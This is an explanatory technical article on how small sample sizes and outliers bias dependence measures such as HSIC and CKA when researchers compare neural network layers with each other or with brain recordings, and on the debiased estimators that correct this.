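# Bias and sample size limits of dependence measures in neural network interpretability

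## What the measures are and why small samples mislead them

A dependence measure is a number that summarises how closely two sets of quantities vary together. Researchers in neural network interpretability, the study of how trained networks work on the inside, use these measures to compare two layers of one network, two networks trained from different random starts, a network and a brain, or a layer and the labels of its inputs. The data have much the same form in every case. The researcher feeds n inputs, such as sentences or images, to both systems and records the activation of every unit, or artificial neuron. This gives two tables with n rows each, one with d1 columns and the other with d2, where row i of each belongs to the same input. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, started from this pair of tables and looked for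 a single number to measure their similarity.

Any such number is an estimate that depends on which n inputs were sampled. The quantity of interest is the population value, which unlimited inputs would give. The two can differ greatly when there are few inputs and many units. Some well-known claims are based on such estimates, including the claims that large models converge on one representation and that networks compress their inputs during training.

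Our running example has n = 500 inputs and two layers of width d = 4,096. These sizes are realistic. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) studied the language model Llama 3 with 483 sentences per language and layers of 4,096 units. At these sizes, each layer's table of activations holds about two million numbers, but there are 16.8 million pairs of units, one from each layer, and the relationship in every pair has to be estimated from the same 500 observations.

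### Five measures

The measures differ in what a score of zero means and in which changes to a representation do not affect the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change it ignores. Most measures ignore the order of the columns, because the numbering of units in a network is arbitrary.

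Mutual information (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\iint p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

Here p(x,y) is the joint probability density, and p(x) and p(y) are the densities of each variable alone. Natural logarithms give MI in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). MI is never negative and has no upper limit for continuous variables. It is zero only when the variables are independent, and it stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of either variable. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, MI is −½ log(1 − ρ²) (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, *Estimating Mutual Information*), so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 0.83 nats.

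The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) works with pairs of inputs. For each layer the researcher builds a Gram matrix, an n by n table of the similarity (the kernel value) between every two inputs. With K and L for the two Gram matrices, and H for the matrix that subtracts row and column means, the usual sample formula is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

If the similarity is a dot product (the linear kernel), HSIC equals the sum of squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. Population HSIC is never negative, but it is not capped at 1, and *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) notes that it does not reach 1 even when one variable determines the other. A population value of zero implies independence only with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian; *Learning Representations for Independence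 Testing* (2024) states the condition. With the linear kernel, zero rules out only linear correlation between units. Rotating or shifting a layer's activations leaves linear HSIC unchanged, but multiplying them all by ten raises it a hundredfold.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes that sensitivity to scale by dividing HSIC by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

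CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0 means the same thing as an HSIC of 0 with the same kernel. Linear CKA is unchanged when a layer's activations are rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others.

Canonical correlation is the largest correlation obtainable between a weighted sum of one layer's units and a weighted sum of the other's:

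$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv)$$

The method then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and papers often report an average over all the pairs. The value lies between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the layers have no linear relation. Applying an invertible linear transformation to a layer, even one that stretches it unevenly, doesn't change the value. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation once the width reaches n.

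Maximal correlation drops the restriction to weighted sums and allows any functions φ and ψ with finite, non-zero variance:

$$R(X,Y)=\sup_{\varphi,\,\psi}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\varphi(X),\psi(Y)\big)$$

*Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a variable x spread evenly around zero and its square. The ordinary correlation between x and x² is zero, even though x completely determines x². The maximal correlation is 1, since φ can be the squaring function. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (Chang and Chen, 2024) lists the basic properties of maximal correlation: it lies between 0 and 1, it is zero only under independence, and applying a function to either variable can never raise it. A one-to-one function therefore leaves it unchanged, because a second function can undo the first. For jointly Gaussian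 layers, it equals the largest canonical correlation.

### Bias and variance

An estimate can miss its population value in two ways. Variance is its scatter from sample to sample around its own average. Bias is the gap between that average and the population value. The expected squared error is the sum of the two parts, as in the decomposition that Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, take as their starting point:

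$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A second sample of 500 inputs will reveal variance as a difference between the two estimates, but it won't reveal bias, because on average both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

The simplest example is the sample correlation r between two independent variables. It averages zero, which is correct, but its square averages 1/(n − 1) for n observations. If we subtract the mean from each variable's n values and scale the results to length 1, we get two vectors in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and r is the cosine of the angle between them. The squared cosines between the second vector and n − 1 perpendicular axes, one of them along the first vector, add up to 1. Under independence, no axis is more likely than another to line up with the second vector, so each squared cosine averages 1/(n − 1). That is 0.11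 for ten observations and 0.0020 for 500, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so scatter in r biases r² upward. Scatter also biases other curved functions of the data. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that even an unbiased estimate of the probability density yields a biased MI, because MI is a non-linear function of the density. In the Gaussian formula above, a small r contributes about r²/2, so 500 observations of two independent variables give a false MI of about 0.001 nats on average.

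If every unit has variance 1 in the sample, linear HSIC is the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of units. Each squared correlation has an upward bias of about 0.002, and the standing example has 16.8 million pairs, so the biases add up to 33,622 where the true value is zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the corresponding formula, d1 × d2/(n − 1), for independent representations with uncorrelated units of variance 1. If the units are also Gaussian and independent of one another, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 12. Anyone who repeated the experiment with 500 fresh inputs would get nearly the same wrong answer and could easily take the agreement as evidence that it was right.

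The direction of the bias depends on the estimator. Small samples generally inflate the plug-in versions of HSIC and CKA, but other estimators can be biased downward. *MIST* (2025) compares several MI estimators and finds that the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues underestimates MI in every medium- and high-dimensional setting tested.

### Plug-in estimators and U-statistics

A plug-in estimator applies the population formula directly to the observed sample. A U-statistic is unbiased because it averages only over groups of distinct observations. Suppose the target is the square of an unknown mean μ. The plug-in estimate squares the sample average, which is the same as averaging the product of observations i and j over all n² combinations, including the n cases where i and j are the same observation. Products of two distinct observations average μ², while products of an observation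 with itself average μ² + σ², where σ² is the variance. Those n products bias the estimate upward by σ²/n, and the U-statistic removes this bias by leaving them out.

Gram matrices have the same flaw on a larger scale. With 4,096 uncorrelated units of variance 1, the similarity of an input with itself is about 4,096, while the similarity of two different inputs averages zero and typically differs from it by about 64. HSIC multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds up the products. The 500 diagonal entries contribute about 16.8 million each, and dividing their total by 499² gives roughly 33,700. Centring accounts for the small difference from 33,622. Almost all of the false score therefore comes from comparing inputs with themselves. Xiong and colleagues also trace the bias to these self-comparisons, and the U-statistic for HSIC begins by setting both diagonals to zero.

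*Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) restates a result of Gretton and colleagues that the bias of the plug-in HSIC is of order 1/n. The bias in the linear example also shrinks at this rate, but the multiplier is the product of the two widths, so reducing the bias from 33,622 to about 17 would take a million inputs.

The U-statistic estimator of HSIC averages exactly zero for independent data, so it must sometimes be negative, although the population HSIC never is. Using U-statistics does not fully remove the bias from CKA, because CKA is a ratio. Xiong and colleagues show that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Debiased CKA, which uses U-statistics in the numerator and denominator, keeps a small bias from the division.

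### The null baseline

The null baseline is the average score that an estimator gives to two independent representations. Ideally it would be zero. For the squared correlation it is 1/(n − 1), where n is the sample size, and in general it depends on the measure, the preprocessing, the sample size and the widths of both representations.

A baseline that varies with n and d does more damage than a constant error would, because it changes the ranking of layers. If every score were 0.3 too high, the ranking of layers and the differences between them would stay the same. Linear regression, which Kornblith and colleagues include among their similarity measures, is the simplest example. When one variable is fitted as a weighted sum of d unrelated units, the fit appears to explain on average d/(n − 1) of its variance, up to a maximum of 1.

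| Width d | Variance "explained" by unrelated units, n = 500 | The same, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In a comparison of a 50-unit layer and a 250-unit layer on 500 inputs, the wider layer would appear five times as predictive even if no relation were present in either. Two papers that used the same layers but different sample sizes would disagree for the same reason. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder. They find that the baseline for plug-in CKA grows in proportion to d/n to leading order, and they show that width inflates the score even when the two representations share a signal.

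Formulas for the baseline exist only for some measures and some kinds of data. The permutation null instead estimates the baseline from the data. The researcher keeps one table fixed, shuffles the rows of the other so that inputs no longer match, and computes the score again. Shuffling preserves each table's width, sample size and correlations among its own units. Repeating the shuffle gives a distribution of scores under no relationship, and the researcher compares the observed score with it. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. In their synthetic tests with independent data, the procedure's false positive rate was at or below the intended 5 percent.

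A permutation null tests whether a score exceeds chance, but it does not by itself give the population value when the representations are related. Xiong and colleagues object to resampled zero points because these leave in place the bias from limited inputs and units. The objection seems right for magnitudes. The plug-in CKA of a layer with itself is 1 at any sample size, so it has no bias there, and subtracting a large null baseline would turn a correct 1 into something much lower. An estimator can also be unbiased at zero but biased elsewhere. Kraskov and colleagues found numerically that their nearest-neighbour estimate of MI has a baseline of zero for independent variables, yet the same estimator falls short in the *MIST* comparison.

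### Width and effective dimension

Width alone overstates the problem for many real layers, because their units are correlated and most of the variance lies in a few directions. The participation ratio measures how many directions count. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, that is, the variances along its principal directions, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

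If the spectrum is flat, with 4,096 eigenvalues all equal to 1, the participation ratio is 4,096²/4,096 = 4,096. If it is steep, with eigenvalues falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096, they add up to 8.90 and their squares to 1.64, so the participation ratio is 8.90²/1.64, or about 48. Trained language models seem to be closer to the steep case. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured participation ratios of about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the final layer of small transformers 768 units wide.

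The participation ratio (PR) determines how large the bias is relative to real structure. For two independent layers with any covariances, the average linear HSIC divided by the geometric mean of each layer's population HSIC with itself is √(PR1 × PR2)/(n − 1). With 500 inputs, this ratio is 8.2 for two layers with flat covariance spectra and just under 0.1 for two with steep spectra. Two pairs of layers with identical widths can therefore have very different null baselines, and a correction based only on n and d would be wrong for at least one pair.

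Unfortunately the participation ratio is itself an estimate with a small-sample bias, and this one runs downward. A covariance matrix from n inputs has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, which puts a ceiling on any dimension computed from them, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the plug-in value. When every unit is on record, it amounts to adding reciprocals:

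$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

At n = 500, the steep layer would measure 44 instead of 48, a tolerable error, but the flat layer would measure about 446 instead of 4,096. A measured value close to n therefore suggests that the sample size, rather than the network, determines the result.

### Why n is small, and often smaller than it looks

Small samples are sometimes unavoidable. In brain recordings, each image takes up time with a living subject, and experimenters have to repeat images to average out noise, which leaves less time for new ones. Labelled or specially prepared inputs are also limited; the 483 sentences of Chun and colleagues come from a translation collection that covers more than 200 languages. In other cases, using a few hundred inputs is closer to a convention. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026)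 reports that REEF, a method for checking whether one language model derives from another, computes CKA on 200 probe samples.

Memory is another reason samples stay small, since a Gram matrix grows with the square of n. It has 250,000 entries for 500 inputs and 625 million for 25,000, or about 5 gigabytes per layer at eight bytes each. This is inconvenient but manageable. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) computes HSIC on all 25,000 inputs by processing the matrix in blocks of rows, for layers 1,024 and 2,048 units wide, and its debiased CKA for shuffled pairs is at most 0.00054. A linear kernel doesn't require the n by n matrix, because the covariances between units give the same result. There seems to be little reason to keep n at 500 for an artificial network when unlabelled text or images are plentiful.

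But more rows help only if they add new information. The formulas so far assume independent inputs, which neighbouring words of a text, frames of a video or photographs of one object are not. Suppose the 500 inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 from each of 25 passages, and that the activations of two tokens from the same passage correlate at 0.5 in both layers. For two otherwise unrelated units, the variance of the sample correlation is then about (1 + 19 × 0.5 × 0.5)/500, the same as for 87 independent inputs. The baseline of the squared correlation rises from 0.0020 to 0.0115. Translations pose the same problem, since nine versions of 483 sentences make 4,347 rows but amount to far fewer independent inputs. Chun and colleagues analysed each language separately and averaged the results.

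Related inputs also weaken both remedies. A U-statistic leaves out each token's comparison with itself but keeps its comparisons with the 19 others from the same passage, so part of the bias comes back. A permutation null that shuffles single tokens breaks up the passages and produces the baseline for 500 independent inputs. That baseline is too low, so unrelated layers will appear to score above chance. Gröger and colleagues note that, for grouped or clustered samples, their own method needs restricted permutations that preserve the dependence within groups. In the example, this means shuffling whole passages while keeping the tokens inside each one in order.

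## CKA between unrelated data: random matrices and brain recordings

Linear CKA is the usual choice for comparing layers, and *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the machine learning community's preferred measure of similarity. Most of the work that paper cites compares artificial networks, where thousands of images are easy to find. Neuroscientists who compare a network with a brain often have only hundreds of images, and at that size the plug-in version of CKA can give a high score to two unrelated data sets.

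Statisticians knew of this bias years before CKA became popular. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, a 1970s measure of correlation between two tables, and Smilde and colleagues published a formula for its inflation in 2008. Kornblith and colleagues added a corrected version in an update to their CKA paper. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out that uncorrected scores kept appearing even so. They call the uncorrected, plug-in version biased CKA. They also list papers that use CKA for more than measurement, including a 2023 project that trained a network to raise its CKA with recordings from macaque visual cortex, and note that these papers don't specify whether they used the corrected version.

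### Random matrices

Their first test compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, filled with independent draws from a normal distribution, with other random tables, each with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The true similarity is zero in every case. Debiased CKA stayed at zero over the whole range, as did RV2, a variant of the RV coefficient that leaves out the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Biased CKA rose when the second table had more columns.

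The approximation of Smilde and colleagues, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, shows how far it climbs:

$$\mathrm{RV}\approx\frac{d_1 d_2}{\sqrt{\big(d_1^2+(n+1)d_1\big)\big(d_2^2+(n+1)d_2\big)}}$$

For this experiment, the formula gives an expected score of 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. According to the paper's abstract, independent random data drives biased CKA to its maximum value, but this is true only if both tables have far more columns than rows. With one table fixed at 1,024 columns, the expected score levels off near 0.71 as the other widens.

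### Brain recordings

The second set of experiments used THINGS, a public collection of human brain responses to photographs of objects. The functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track blood oxygen in small volumes of brain called voxels, came from three people viewing 720 images. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, came from three people viewing 1,854 images, with 39 sensors over the back of the head. Murphy and colleagues ran the same images through two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, the second of which has stages modelled on the mammalian visual system.

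Each comparison had three conditions. In the matched condition, row i of both tables belonged to the same image. In the shuffled condition, the researchers permuted the rows of the brain table, so the real brain responses no longer lined up with their images. In the random condition, they replaced the brain table with random numbers of the same shape.

| Brain table | Biased CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
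| Random numbers | High for both networks | Zero |
| Shuffled fMRI or MEG | Positive, rising through the layers | Zero |
| Matched fMRI (primary visual cortex) | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| Matched MEG | Equal to shuffled | Zero |

Biased CKA rises steadily through both networks, and the curve is the same for the matched MEG data and the shuffled data. A researcher who had only the matched data might well publish the rise as evidence of brain-like processing. The zero from debiased CKA doesn't prove that MEG and the networks share nothing, and Murphy and colleagues expect cleaner recordings or different preprocessing to reveal some alignment.

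For fMRI, the correction changed the scientific result as well as the scores. Earlier work had found that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of image networks and later areas resemble the upper layers. Debiased CKA recovered this pattern, but biased CKA did not. In the left parahippocampal place area, biased CKA was nearly identical for matched and shuffled data, and debiased CKA showed no alignment. Murphy and colleagues then shuffled a growing share of the images. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the scores against the first layers of ResNet18 fell gradually, as they should if the original score reflected the images. In the parahippocampal area, neither the biased nor the debiased score changed.

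The regions also differ in size, with V1 averaging 997 voxels per person and the left fusiform face area 112. If random numbers replaced the brain data for 720 images, the formula above would give V1 about twice the face area's score against any fixed network layer. A ranking of brain regions by biased CKA can therefore partly reflect their voxel counts.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that their debiased scores for fMRI are small because they used only 720 images. This seems doubtful, because a small set of images makes an almost unbiased estimate vary more but shouldn't lower its average. Measurement noise is a more likely cause, because it increases the brain table's HSIC with itself but not its HSIC with the network.

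### Where the false score comes from

CKA divides one HSIC by the geometric mean of two others. All three are too large, and their errors don't cancel. We can see why by counting the terms for the standard example of 500 inputs and two independent layers of 4,096 units, all with variance 1.

The false total in the numerator comes from the diagonal, where each input's similarity with itself is the squared length of its activations, about 4,096. The 500 diagonal products add up to about 8.4 billion, while the off-diagonal products average zero.

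In the denominator, each Gram matrix meets itself. The diagonal again contributes about 8.4 billion. The off-diagonal entries no longer cancel, because each is now squared, and a squared entry averages 4,096. Together they contribute about 1.0 billion. These entries hold the real geometry of the layer, meaning which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart, and the diagonal outweighs them eight to one. The ratio is then

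$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{8.4}{8.4+1.0}\approx 0.89$$

With n and d in place of the numbers, the diagonal contributes nd² and the off-diagonal entries about n²d. For Gaussian data a slightly more careful count gives the formula of Smilde and colleagues at equal widths:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

Increasing the number of inputs from 500 to 10,000 lowers the CKA score from 0.89 to 0.29, which would still look like meaningful similarity in a published heatmap. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 78,000 inputs.

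The diagonal also compresses real differences. If two such layers have a population CKA of c, the same count gives a plug-in value of roughly (c + d/n)/(1 + d/n). In this example, population values of 0, 0.3 and 1 become 0.89, 0.92 and 1, so the whole scale fits into the top ninth of the range. This helps explain why matched fMRI data scored only slightly above shuffled data on biased CKA. Murphy and colleagues treat subtracting the shuffled score as a rough way to isolate the real alignment, but the compression makes the result too small, and here a population value of 0.3 would shrink to 0.03.

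### Layers with unequal variances

Real layers don't have 4,096 equal and uncorrelated directions of variation. To cover the general case, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the first layer along its principal directions, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on those of the second. The squared length of an input now averages Σλ instead of d, and a squared off-diagonal entry averages Σλ² instead of d. Substituting these into the count gives

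$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{n\,\sum\lambda\,\sum\mu}{\sqrt{\big[n(\sum\lambda)^2+n^2\sum\lambda^2\big]\big[n(\sum\mu)^2+n^2\sum\mu^2\big]}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by n Σλ Σμ leaves only the sample size and the two participation ratios, since each is (Σλ)²/Σλ² for its layer:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}_1\right)\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}_2\right)}}$$

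Width has dropped out and matters only through the participation ratio.

| Participation ratio of both layers | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The upper rows are the realistic ones for trained networks, so the figure of 0.89 overstates the bias in most comparisons between two trained layers. At a participation ratio of 50, unrelated layers score about 0.09 on 500 inputs. Sample size can't explain a reported CKA of 0.8 between two such layers, but it might explain most of a CKA of 0.15.

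Even a low baseline is a problem when it varies between layers. Oskin's small transformers had participation ratios of about ten in the middle layers and seventy at the end. On 500 inputs, two unrelated middle layers with those ratios would have a CKA of 0.02 and two unrelated final layers 0.12, although all the layers have the same width. A plot of CKA against depth would then make two unrelated models appear to grow more similar towards the output.

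Preprocessing can also move a layer down the table. For the steep spectrum from the first section, removing the largest principal component, a common cleaning step, raises the participation ratio from 48 to 97 and the baseline from 0.09 to 0.16. Whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance, would raise the baseline to 0.89.

The formula also explains why shuffled brain data and random numbers gave different biased scores, even though both are unrelated to the network's activations. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations among voxels and hence the steep spectrum, while independent random numbers have a flat spectrum. This difference alone would separate the two scores. Murphy and colleagues offer another explanation, that biased CKA responds in part to a general pattern shared by all fMRI responses to images. They also tried random numbers with the mean and standard deviation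 of each real voxel and got the same results as with plain noise. The formula predicts this, because matching each voxel's mean and standard deviation doesn't make the voxels correlate.

*Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) gives an exact result for shuffled data from any distribution. The average linear CKA over all possible shuffles equals the geometric mean of the two sample participation ratios, divided by n − 1. Two layers with the steep spectrum each have a sample participation ratio of about 44 at n = 500, so their average CKA over shuffles is 44/499, or about 0.09. A researcher can therefore compute the average null score of a published comparison from the two spectra, without running any shuffles. The result also explains why the shuffled curves rose through the layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The brain table was the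 same throughout, so the rise must have come from the participation ratios of the network layers.

A very steep spectrum keeps the baseline low but makes CKA depend almost entirely on the first principal component. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found long runs of layers in large image networks in which one principal component held most of the variance. The participation ratio of such a layer is below 4, so the baseline on 500 inputs is below 0.01. But as that component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the first components of the two layers. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component, the high similarity between those layers almost disappeared.

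### An unbiased estimate of HSIC

The remedy comes from work on feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables to use for predicting a label. *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, a conference paper from 2007, introduced an unbiased estimator of HSIC, and Song, Smola and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, developed the framework further. With K̃ and L̃ for the two Gram matrices after setting their diagonals to zero, and **1** for a column of n ones, the estimator is

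$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term in the brackets sums the products of matching entries over all pairs of distinct inputs. A large positive sum means that pairs of inputs that are similar in one layer tend to be similar in the other.

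The other two terms provide the centring. The second multiplies the sum of all entries in one matrix by the sum of all entries in the other, which accounts for the general level of similarity in each layer. The third multiplies each input's row sum in one matrix by its row sum in the other and adds up the products, which accounts for inputs that are unusually similar to all the others.

Both of these terms contain products in which an input occurs twice, such as the similarity of inputs 1 and 2 in one layer times the similarity of inputs 1 and 3 in the other. The divisors n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 make these repeats cancel. The whole expression then reduces to an average over groups of two, three and four distinct inputs, in which no input is compared with itself. The estimator therefore needs at least four inputs.

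Suppose, for example, that layers A and B each have a single unit and are given the same four inputs. A's activations are 1, 1, −1, −1, and B's are the same four values in a random order, independent of A. Flipping the sign of all of B's activations doesn't change HSIC, so B has only three distinct orders, all equally likely.

Take the order 1, −1, 1, −1. Of the six pairs of inputs, two have a product of similarities equal to 1 and four have −1. Each pair occurs twice in the matrix, so the first term is −4. Every row of either zero-diagonal matrix sums to −1. All the entries of each matrix therefore sum to −4, and the second term is 16/6, or 2.67. The third term is 4, with a multiplier of 2/2. The estimate is (−4 + 2.67 − 4)/4 = −1.33. The other two orders work the same way:

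| Activations in layer B | Plug-in HSIC | Unbiased HSIC | Biased CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The plug-in estimate is never negative, so an accidental match in one of the three orders raises its average above zero. The unbiased estimate is negative in the other two orders, which offsets the match. Replacing negative debiased scores with zero undoes this correction. The last column would become 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.33, the same as biased CKA.

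### Debiased and minibatch CKA

Debiased CKA uses this estimator three times in the CKA ratio, once for the pair of layers and once for each layer with itself. It ranges from −1 to 1. A negative score means only that the layers agreed less in the sample than they would by chance on average, not that they are opposites. For independent Gaussian layers, the standard deviation is about √2/n, whatever the spectrum. That is 0.003 for 500 inputs and 0.002 for the 720 images of the fMRI experiment, so even a debiased score of 0.02 is hard to attribute to chance.

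Shuffling the rows of one layer changes the numerator of this ratio but neither of the two terms under the square root, so debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, as in the example with four inputs. It can still be biased for layers that are related. The estimates in the denominator vary from sample to sample, and because one over a square root is a curved function, an estimate that is 10 percent too low raises the score by more than one that is 10 percent too high lowers it. The errors in the numerator and denominator are also correlated, because both are computed from the same inputs. According to a comment in the demo code for *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA may still be biased with the debiasing option on.

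No formula can remove this bias completely. If only finitely many different inputs exist, each with some probability, then the average of any statistic computed from n independent inputs is a polynomial in those probabilities. HSIC is a polynomial of degree four in them, so it can have an unbiased estimator. CKA contains a division and a square root, and in general no polynomial equals it. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the division. Their centred kernel distance is the sum of each layer's HSIC with itself, minus twice the HSIC between the two layers. This distance has an unbiased estimator, but it depends on the scale of the activations.

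In practice the leftover bias is small, far smaller than the bias the correction removes. For Gaussian layers with the steep spectrum and n = 500, a layer's HSIC with itself varies by about 8 percent from sample to sample, and the curvature inflates the score by about 0.25 percent for each layer. However, the correction accounts only for the limited number of inputs. Recording only some of a system's units, as every brain scan does, adds a separate bias.

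Nguyen and colleagues used the same estimator to deal with memory limits. They wanted to compare every pair of layers in networks too large for them to hold all the activations at once, so they worked through the test images in minibatches of 256. For each batch they computed the three unbiased HSIC values. They averaged each of the three over all k batches and divided only at the end:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i,L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i,K_i)}\;\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_i,L_i)}}$$

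Averaging over batches wouldn't work with the plug-in estimator, because it would reduce the scatter but leave the bias of a 256-input sample. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 equal-variance units would score 0.94 however many batches were averaged. With the unbiased estimator, the expected value of each HSIC estimate doesn't depend on batch size. Averaging the HSICs before dividing also helps, because the ratio has little bias when its denominator is well averaged. Computing a debiased CKA for each batch and averaging those would keep the larger ratio bias of 256 inputs.

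Nguyen and colleagues proved that the batch averages converge to the unbiased HSIC of the full data set as the number of random partitions grows. This holds because every group of four inputs has the same chance of landing together in a batch. However, the method only compares inputs within the same batch. One pass through 10,000 images in batches of 256 covers about 2.6 percent of all pairs, and the ten passes Nguyen and colleagues made cover about 23 percent, so the result varies somewhat more than a single calculation on all the images.

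### When a few inputs dominate

So far the calculations have treated all inputs as carrying similar weight. HSIC is a sum of products of similarities, and for an input whose activations are far larger than the rest those products can swamp the sum. Davari and colleagues worked out how bad this can get for plug-in linear CKA. They took a layer's activations X, made a copy, left a fraction ρ of the inputs (the set S) where they were and moved all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

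$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

The formula also covers a single outlier. Moving every input except one is equivalent to moving that one the other way, because centring removes any shift shared by the whole table. With 500 inputs, ρ is 1/500 and the first factor is 1/499. The second factor is 1 if the outlier started at a typical distance from the mean, and the third is 6.7 for a layer with a measured participation ratio of 45. The limit is 0.013, so two representations that agree perfectly on 499 of 500 inputs can have a CKA close to zero.

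Reaching that limit takes an extreme outlier. In a layer like this one, a single input must be between eight and nine times as long as a typical one to contribute as much to the layer's HSIC with itself as the other 499 combined. Davari and colleagues saw the same effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they moved the last-layer representation of one of 10,000 training images, CKA fell towards zero, but only at large distances. Moving a whole class lowered CKA at much smaller distances. CKA dropped to about zero even though they chose a direction that left the boundaries of a linear classifier intact, so the same classifier still sorted both the original and shifted representations with over 90 percent accuracy.

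They also retrained a network so that its layer-by-layer CKA heatmap would resemble pictures they chose, including a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent, compared with 85.9 percent before. In other runs, they raised the similarity between the first and last layers, or between all layers. When they plotted the last hidden layer of a network from these runs, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, although the training objective did not explicitly call for outliers.

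These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that ordinary networks need not behave this way. Some do, however. A later study by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, which Davari and colleagues cite, traced the long runs of similar layers in large networks to a few dominant images with shared characteristics.

Debiasing only partly protects CKA from outliers. A single outlier in a direction that no other input uses affects only one entry of the Gram matrix, its similarity with itself, which the unbiased estimator discards. Several outliers in the same direction also have large similarities with one another, and the estimator keeps those off-diagonal entries. Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator for their heatmaps, and the runs of similar layers still appeared.

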